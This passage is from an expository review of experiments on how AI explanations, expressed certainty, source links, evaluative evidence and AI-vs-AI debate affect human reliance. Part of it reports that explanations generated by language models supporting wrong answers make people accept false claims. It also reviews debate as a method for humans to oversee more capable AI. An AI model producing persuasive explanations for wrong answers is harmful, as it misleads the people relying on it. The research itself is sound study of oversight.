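| Several detailed reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix to improve its survey data, or moving to a safe depth of 5 metres | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix to improve its survey data | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |
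| Several brief reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix, or moving to a safe depth | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |

The version with several brief reasons did significantly better than the other two on both measures of understanding, but the differences in trust were not significant. In the second video, the system's most likely reason changed as more data came in. People who had seen several reasons were better prepared for this change than people who had seen only one, which was then replaced by another.

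These results show only how well the experts felt they understood the vehicle, because nobody tested whether they had understood it correctly. The experts also had little to learn, having rated their prior understanding at over 6 out of 7. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is why they preferred less detail, whereas Kulesza and colleagues had found that many detailed reasons worked best for ordinary users of a song recommender. That explanation is plausible, but the song study was too small for statistical tests. The advantage of brief reasons also may not last, since by the third video the group given one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

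The researchers built these explanations by asking an expert to talk through videos of missions and turning the commentary into a decision tree. This method works for any vehicle, however its software makes decisions, but even the most detailed explanation is only as sound as the expert's interpretation. If the vehicle had spiralled up because of a software bug, the system could have given only the reasons in the expert's tree.

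#### History and context

A later Heriot-Watt experiment did test whether people had understood. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed members of the public videos of a simulated inspection robot that failed in five of its seven missions, in one case because it ran low on power. After each video, people chose what had gone wrong from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation, using 238 sets of responses.

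| Information in the explanation | Correct identification of the failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal | Little change | Little change |
| That it could not continue | Slightly worse, but not significantly | Little change |
| That it could not continue, and what it had done before | Slightly worse, but not significantly | Rose |
| That it could not continue, and why | Improved | Rose |
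| That it could not continue, what it had done before, and why | Improved | Rose |

Robb and colleagues conclude that adding a robot's earlier actions (*history*) to an explanation of its failure increases trust and confidence and helps people keep an accurate picture of the robot, but only if the explanation also includes the circumstances behind the failure (*context*).

The condition matters, but it doesn't apply equally to all three effects. With history but no context, people became surer of their diagnosis although it got no better, which is worrying. A list of events can seem like an explanation if it ends with the event the reader is wondering about. For the tunnel robot, such a message might be "I finished the eighth section, received a low-battery warning and continued." The operator would know what had happened but not why the robot had ignored the warning.

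The evidence that history helps is weaker. Context improved people's diagnoses whether or not the explanation included history. Trust was highest for the version with both history and context, but it was significantly higher than for only two others, the goal alone and the statement that the robot could not continue. Neither included history or context, so the comparisons cannot show which of the two raised trust.

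### Order

The first few decisions people see a system make can have a lasting effect on their impression of it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues varied whether people saw an explainable system's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw its weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do. Those who saw its strengths early judged its abilities more accurately but relied on it too much.

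The group that underestimated the system made fewer errors than the group with a more accurate view of it, presumably because too much trust caused more errors in these tasks than too little. For a system that rarely fails, an early failure could do more harm than good by leading operators to overrule it when it is right.

Within a single explanation, the robot could state its decision before or after its reasons. Putting the reasons first might encourage the operator to reach her own conclusion before she learns the robot's, and to notice if the two differ. It might also leave her unsure what the reasons are meant to support until she reaches the end.

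The experiments on length and certainty can't show whether order affects what readers conclude, because their texts put the answer at or near the beginning. Robb and colleagues changed the order unintentionally. In their low-battery example, the version with context alone begins with the failure and then gives the cause, while the version that adds history starts with the robot's departure and ends with the failure. Any difference between the two versions could come from the extra information or from the order. A simple experiment could separate these effects by giving half the readers the robot's three sentences with the decision first, giving the other half the same sentences with the decision last, and asking both groups how much charge is left.

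### Text alongside charts

A fair comparison of words and graphics must present the same content in both. The study of 200 readers of health predictions did not, because its only explanation written as a sentence was also its only counterfactual.

Carenini and Moore's experiments help show whether text adds anything when the reader already has the facts in charts. A concise, tailored argument made people like a new house more, while the long argument and the untailored one had no reliable effect. Some text can therefore change how much readers agree without giving them new facts. No group read the argument without charts, so the experiments don't show whether text or charts would work better alone.

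### Expressed certainty

People often misinterpret doubt expressed in numbers and tend to find words more intuitive. Wording can also indicate whose doubt it is. "I'm not sure, but" presents the doubt as the system's own, while "It's not clear, but" presents the matter as uncertain in general.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested both on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most could use a fictional search engine that answered in a paragraph with links, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. It was right about four questions and wrong about four. In two of the groups, the researchers randomly chose half of its answers to begin with an expression of doubt. Participants could also search the internet.

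| Version | Same answer as the system | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Correct answers | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") differed significantly from no doubt on all four measures, while impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") differed on none. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal wording seemed to have the greater effect on agreement. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the doubtful ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.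 The evidence that doubt lowers agreement is fairly good, but the evidence that the pronoun matters is much weaker.

Accuracy improved even though the doubts were random and so gave no clue to which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about as well on plain answers (73.6% correct) as on doubtful ones (75.7%). Frequent doubts may have made them warier of the system in general. Because the system was wrong half the time, almost anything that made people rely on it less would help, and people without it did best. If the system had been right nine times out of ten, the same wariness might have lowered their accuracy.

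Doubt also led people in the first-person group to search the internet themselves more often. They reported doing so for 34.1% of answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. But their sense of understanding the system barely changed. In all three groups that had the system, people somewhat agreed that they knew what its answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong.

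#### From "maybe" to "certain"

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty confident it's" led to reliance 84% of the time, though it seems almost interchangeable with "I'm pretty sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which would fit 25 responses per phrase, so a gap of a few points between phrases means little.

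Reliance of 4% is far below the 73.4% agreement that Kim and colleagues found for answers with first-person doubt. Part of the gap comes from measuring agreement, because people without the search engine gave the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time. The rest may come from what followed the doubt. Steyvers and colleagues describe the experiment with opening phrases as a simulated trivia task without real model output, while Kim's readers went on to read a fluent paragraph with sources. If a confident explanation can outweigh the doubt that introduces it, adding "I'm not sure" to an otherwise unchanged text may have less effect than a designer hopes.

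#### Matching the words to the model

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the certainty expressed in explanations. People's confidence rose as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", whichever model had written the explanation. Since readers respond to this wording, it matters whether it reflects how likely the model is to be right.

The models' default explanations gave readers little indication of whether an answer was right. The probabilities a language model assigns internally to its possible answers were more informative. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, so the exact gap may not apply to current systems. But the result shows that a model can contain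 useful information about its own reliability that its explanations don't convey.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the models' internal probabilities, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. They kept only the judgements in which the random wording happened to match. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations were, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. The result is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its probabilities. Over time, people using one might rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

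With better-matched wording, people could tell more often that the model's answer was doubtful, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve because they did not know the subjects well enough to find better ones. The tunnel operator has an advantage because she can ask the technician if the robot tells her it is unsure about the sensor.

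## When does an explanation lead people to accept a wrong answer?

The tunnel operator has less reason to call the technician if the robot explains clearly and sensibly why it is continuing. If the robot's records are out of date, that explanation may lead her to let it continue. Experiments can detect this kind of overreliance only if they count people's responses to right and wrong answers separately.

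### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a system advises someone on 100 choices, each with two options, and is right about 70 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
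|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 12 | 68 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| With explanations | 63 | 21 | 84 | 63 + 9 = 72 |

She now agrees with the system in 84 cases instead of 68. She accepts good advice in seven more cases but bad advice in nine more, so she makes two fewer correct decisions overall. A company that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped her.

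The result depends on how often the system is right. If it were right about 90 of 100 choices, the same changes in acceptance would gain her nine correct decisions and lose her three. The explanations raise her overall accuracy if the system is right about more than 75, even though they make each error harder to catch. That trade-off may be good for film recommendations but terrible for a machine whose rare errors are disastrous.

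Agreement is also a weak measure of overreliance because people may have held the same view before they saw the advice. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) therefore asked people for a judgment before and after showing them the advice. Many other experiments record only the final answer, so their measures of overreliance include some mistakes people would have made without the advice.

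### Reasons without content

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. Uninformative explanations seem to have had a similar effect in a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues.

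Langer's participants were deciding whether to do as someone asked, and Eiband's were judging their own understanding, so neither result shows that an empty explanation makes people accept a wrong answer. Later experiments suggest that the quality of a reason makes a difference, which would mean that its mere presence is not enough.

### Reviews, logic questions and false claims

Several early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people. Participants could have done even better by always accepting the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other.

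Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

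For the LSAT questions, the researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same style. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read a competent, human-written argument for the wrong answer.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% right when they also saw an explanation of its answer. But the averages combined opposite effects. For both beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw the explanation did worse when the AI was wrong.

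Book reviews were an exception. On the reviews the AI got wrong, people performed better with explanations. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to ignore the AI, even when its highlights looked convincing.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations from a language model, GPT-3.5, against the passages a search engine might return. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Different groups saw different evidence:

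- the claim alone;
- ten paragraphs from Wikipedia;
- the model's verdict with an explanation based on those paragraphs;
- two explanations from the model, one for each verdict;
- the paragraphs and the single explanation together.

People who read the single explanation got 74% of claims right and took about one minute per claim. People who read the paragraphs got 73% right and took about two and a half minutes. The explanation looks better overall, but the results for the 78% of claims where the model's verdict was right were very different from the results where it was wrong.

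| What people saw | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no evidence. Showing explanations for both verdicts removed most of this harm, but also much of the benefit when the model was right, because people had to work out which side to believe. Overall, people who read both explanations did no better than people who read the paragraphs. These results don't show whether opposing arguments can work better in other forms.

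When the model was wrong, people given both the explanation and the paragraphs scored 43%, compared with 54% for people given only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, this difference is suggestive at best. People spent as long on the combined version as on the paragraphs alone, so they apparently didn't skip the evidence.

The claims the model got wrong were also harder. People without evidence did worse on them, and the model made more mistakes when the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary facts. But difficulty cannot explain the gap between 35% and 49%, because both groups judged the same kind of claims.

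### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the separate effects of explanations and source links. In their experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

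The researchers generated the explanations in the summer of 2024 by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
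| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and wrong. Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want.

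People agreed more with the wrong answers even when nothing came with them. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so many participants would have chosen the wrong answer without Theta. The 78.2% reflects both Theta's influence and people's own mistaken beliefs, so the changes between rows are better evidence than the figure in any single row.

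Explanations also slightly raised overall accuracy here, because the gain on right answers (11 points) was larger than the loss on wrong ones (4.6 points). The designs would rank differently with a more accurate system. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a system that was right nine times out of ten, they would get about 74% right with explanations and links, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. They would still catch the most errors with links alone. People might behave differently, though, once they noticed how good the system was.

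Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still got only 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The links may not explain all of this difference, because people who chose to look may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

The effect of explanations on people's questions may matter more for scrutability. Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% wrote a question, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. An operator satisfied by such an explanation would stop asking questions before she reached the mistaken fact she could have corrected.

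People may also mistake such an explanation for a record of how the system reached its answer. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine interpreted its explanations as at least somewhat faithful to how it reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

### Explanations for false labels

Danry and colleagues examined how adding an explanation to an AI system's wrong verdict affects what people believe. In the main part of their experiment, 589 people rated how true each of 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation.

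The researchers had GPT-3 write the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They call an explanation *deceptive* if it supports the wrong label, so the term covers mistakes as well as lies. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The averages below come from the study's regression coefficients.

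| What the system provided | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label had a larger effect than the explanation. It raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. The explanation moved each a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction. This modest addition was enough to make people believe false headlines more than true ones, whereas people who saw only the wrong labels still believed the true ones slightly more.

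The paper also reports that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more. But a larger change does not necessarily mean that an explanation was more persuasive. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to become more doubtful after an honest explanation, but plenty of room to become less doubtful after a deceptive one. A fair comparison would need people whose initial opinions were equally far from the positions that the honest and deceptive explanations supported.

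A separate group of 610 people rated trivia statements under the same conditions. Wrong labels changed their beliefs even more than they had for headlines, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. Perhaps people knew so little about the trivia that they deferred to the label with or without an explanation.

People who scored higher on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not clearly less affected by the deceptive explanations. People who trusted AI more were more affected by wrong labels, but adding an explanation did not increase this difference.

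### Valid arguments and false premises

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion, but only if at least one of its premises is false. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises will therefore approve every valid argument, including those with false conclusions.

Two of the claims in Si and colleagues' study show the difference. One was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge and politician, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The claim is true, but the model called it false and then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim," and could reject the verdict without knowing anything about Hughes.

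The other claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. He actually ranks fifth. When asked to support the claim, the model just stated that he ranks third. The inference is valid, because the claim would be true if he did rank third, so readers can find the mistake only if they know the rankings or look them up. The explanation misled some participants.

People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Si and colleagues analysed participants' own accounts of how they had reached the right answer despite the model, and 40.7% relied on a contradiction in the explanation. Since people got only 35% of the wrongly explained claims right, this suggests that noticing a contradiction helped them reach the right answer in about one case in seven.

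Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. One, from Theta, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones.

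The difference was significant, but nearly seven in ten people still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved. Average agreement with wrong answers was about 73% when no explanation was given, so the contradictions mainly cancelled the harm an explanation would otherwise have done. The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, and there were only three examples, so something else about those questions could account for part of the effect.

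Danry and colleagues looked at validity more directly. They split each explanation into premises and a conclusion, judged whether the conclusion followed, and chose roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were significantly less effective when invalid, by about a quarter to a third of a point on the five-point scale. For true headlines, validity made no reliable difference.

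This suggests that some readers notice when a reason fails to support a conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will accept any reason. But the valid and invalid explanations also differed in content, so the evidence is weaker than a comparison of valid and invalid versions of the same explanation would provide. The paper's table for this analysis also lists as many ratings as the whole headline experiment, although the text says the analysis covered only people who saw explanations.

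The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This could help with the claim about Hughes, but not with the one about Torre, because the argument for it is valid. The training might backfire if people came to treat good logic as a sign of truth. Newer language models presumably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 did, so a larger share of their mistakes will probably be false claims supported by valid arguments, like the one about Torre.

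Knowing the subject may do little to protect people from a false premise. Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew about the topic of each headline. Those who said they knew more were generally a little better at doubting false headlines, but this advantage almost disappeared when they saw a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable people may be *more* susceptible to such explanations, but their coefficients fit better with knowledgeable people being about as susceptible as everyone else. People may also have overestimated what they knew.

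If the robot's message to the tunnel operator makes an outdated claim about the sensor, it fails in the same way as the explanation about Torre.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is not inevitable. In their account, people choose, perhaps without realising it, between accepting the system's answer and making the effort to verify it or solve the problem themselves. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes verification much easier than the alternatives. They argue that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

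A simplified version of the choice is that a person checks an answer if

q × b > c

where q is how likely she thinks the system is to be wrong, b is what she gains by catching an error and c is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers c. A bonus for correct answers raises b.

The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

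The highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), which took much longer to solve, but not in easy (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. People could solve the easy mazes almost as quickly as they could check a path.

The researchers then made the same path harder to check by writing it out in words beside the maze, as in "left, up, right, up". In both medium and hard mazes, people given the written path accepted more wrong answers than people given the highlighted path, and did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. This matters for natural-language explanations because the words contained everything needed to catch the error.

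In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that they had been able to check the suggestions even when the bonus was small.

This account fits many of the other results:

- **Links:** Sources gave Theta's users a fairly cheap way to check an answer they could not judge alone, and wrong answers became less persuasive.
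- **Contradictions:** A contradiction costs little to find, because both halves are in the text.
- **Logic questions:** Judging an argument for an LSAT answer takes much the same work as answering the question. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed reported using the explanations to check the AI.
- **Fact-checking:** The explanations from GPT-3.5 were quick to read, but gave people no way to verify the facts in them. The Wikipedia paragraphs took longer and allowed some checking.

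It also fits Yao's results. Participants judged short news-style items with help from an AI system. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw highlights on the words that had contributed most to it. In both groups, final judgments matched about 61% of the wrong predictions. Highlights can show which words influenced the system, but they do not help people check whether the news is true. Revealing the highlights one by one, or adding a cue about the limits of the advice, looked somewhat promising, but the statistical evidence was weak.

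The effort of checking explains less well why people can do worse with an explanation than without one. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people should be about as likely to accept a wrong answer as they were without it. This happened with the written paths. But in the fact-checking experiment, explanations for wrong answers lowered accuracy below that of people with no evidence, and explanations also strengthened the effect of wrong labels on headlines.

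One way to repair the account is to suppose that a persuasive explanation also lowers q. A reader who finds the reasons sensible thinks an error less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile even if it takes no more effort than before. A paragraph about Joe Torre's career seems to give the reader an independent reason to believe the answer, which a list of directions through a maze does not. The drop in follow-up questions to Theta is consistent with this, but none of these experiments measured how likely people thought an error was before they decided whether to check.

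The same reasoning implies that people will check less as AI systems improve, because the chance of an error falls, even if each error still does as much harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this, since they kept the AI's accuracy at 80% in most of their mazes.

Checking was also unusually easy in the mazes, because every wrong path contained a visible mistake and the maze was on the same screen. The operator's screen, by contrast, shows the robot's reason for continuing but not the sensor or the battery. A link from the words "known fault" to a maintenance log would make the reason easier to check, if the technician had recorded the replacement in the log and the operator opened it.

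## Do opposing arguments or questions help people judge better?

A message that gives only reasons for continuing gives the operator little reason to open the maintenance log. Researchers have also tried listing the evidence for and against each option, presenting a debate between two systems, and asking a question and leaving the reader to draw the conclusion.

| Format | What the operator reads |
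|---|---|
| Single argument | "Continuing inspection. Two sections remain. The low-battery warning came from a sensor with a known fault." |
| Evidence for and against each option | "Continue. For: two sections remain. Against: no reliable reading of the battery's charge. Turn back. For: a low-battery warning. Against: the warning came from a sensor with a known fault." |
| Debate | One system argues for continuing, because two sections remain and the sensor is faulty. Another argues for turning back, because the fault record may be out of date and nothing else shows enough charge. Each then answers the other. |
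| Question | "The low-battery warning came from a sensor with a known fault. Does that mean the battery has enough charge for two more sections?" |

None of the new versions includes the fact that a technician has replaced the sensor, because the robot doesn't have that information. But all of them make the operator think about the charge, and the debate also makes her think about the age of the record.

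### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed giving people evidence for each option, a format he called *evaluative AI*. Most explainable systems give an answer and explain why it is correct, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". An evaluative system gives no single recommendation and leaves the judgement to the person. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as making decisions at scale.

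Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The software measured how strongly each feature of the house, such as its age or location, supported each price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) ÷ P(feature | any other price)]

A positive weight supports the price, a negative one counts against it, and zero does neither. The same formula applies to the robot's sensor. Suppose a working sensor gives a warning 90% of the time when the charge is low and 10% of the time when it isn't. The warning's weight in favour of a low charge is then log 9, or about 2.2. If a broken sensor gives warnings equally often in both cases, its warning has a weight of log 1, which is zero.

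Le and colleagues compared three groups. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Same answer as the model when it was wrong | Different answer when the model was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Only the evidence about the model's answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

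Agreement with wrong answers fell by about the same amount in both groups that did not see the model's answer. Hiding the answer therefore seems to have reduced overreliance, while the evidence about all three prices helped people answer correctly more often when the model was right. The groups each took about 18 minutes.

The Brier score measures the gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Scores were significantly better with the evaluative format than with the other two, but the improvement was small. By the paper's formula, someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than any group's average.

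In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. When the evidence for two prices was similar, some of those who saw the evidence about all three prices recognised that the model was uncertain. But for one house the evidence favoured a medium price when the real price was high, and everyone in that group chose medium. An evaluative version of the robot's message could also mislead people, because it would list the outdated fault record as evidence against turning back.

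### Debate

AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so the system with the true answer will tend to win.

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from opposing arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about equally well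 with and without the arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies with better results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges under these conditions. The newer debates had several turns, and debaters could use quotations that software had checked against the hidden text.

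Checked quotations are a more plausible reason for the change than the number of turns or hiding the text, because they give judges something to rely on without reading the text. The number of turns is probably not the main reason, since a second turn did not help Parrish's judges, and language-model judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did equally well with one turn and two. Hiding the text cannot be the whole explanation, since Parrish's judges had not read all of it. However, comparing separate studies cannot isolate the effect of the quotations.

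The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who were given arguments with judges who were given none. Michael and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that judges in Khan's experiments agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Judges can therefore be more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but no more accurate than they would be alone.

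Much of the benefit may come from seeing arguments for both sides, whether or not they respond to each other. In the self-play study, the judge got 56.7% of hard questions right with a single adviser, 62.0% with separate arguments for both answers and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. The judges were models, so the pattern may not hold for people.

#### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

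Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

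Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five conditions, using little-known scientific and technological topics. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 without access to any hidden text.

| Study | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
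|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing from only one adviser. Rahman's judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with a single adviser (22.9%). For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over the adviser was only 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

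The debate group in Carro's study improved by 16 points, but only from below the 50% expected from guessing to 57.6%. Judging by the percentages, the group appears to have had 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The two groups' final scores were only about nine points apart. Still, people improved without checked quotations or a hidden text, so debate may not depend on either.

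When several judges' votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A company could not safely save labour by having another AI system do the judging, because debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate.

### When the system is usually right

The single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was wrong half the time, which is convenient for an experiment but would make a poor product. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. On these figures, debate gives more correct answers only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

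Debate would still help judges catch more of the adviser's mistakes. When the adviser was wrong, judges would reach the right answer about 70% of the time instead of 37%. This could justify using debate for a robot whose errors are rare but disastrous, even if it led to more unnecessary trips back to base.

Evaluative AI involves a similar trade-off. In Le and colleagues' experiment, it reduced agreement with the model's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with its right answers by about seven. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, people would get fewer prices right with evaluative AI than with recommendations if the model were right more than about 76% of the time.

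Recchia and colleagues asked 192 participants hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered after chatting with a language model, whose own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

People who read the two arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that second analysis. Overall, they got 73% right, compared with 69% for people who had not read the arguments, but this was not a reliable improvement. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have got 75% right. Explanations for both verdicts had a similar effect in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

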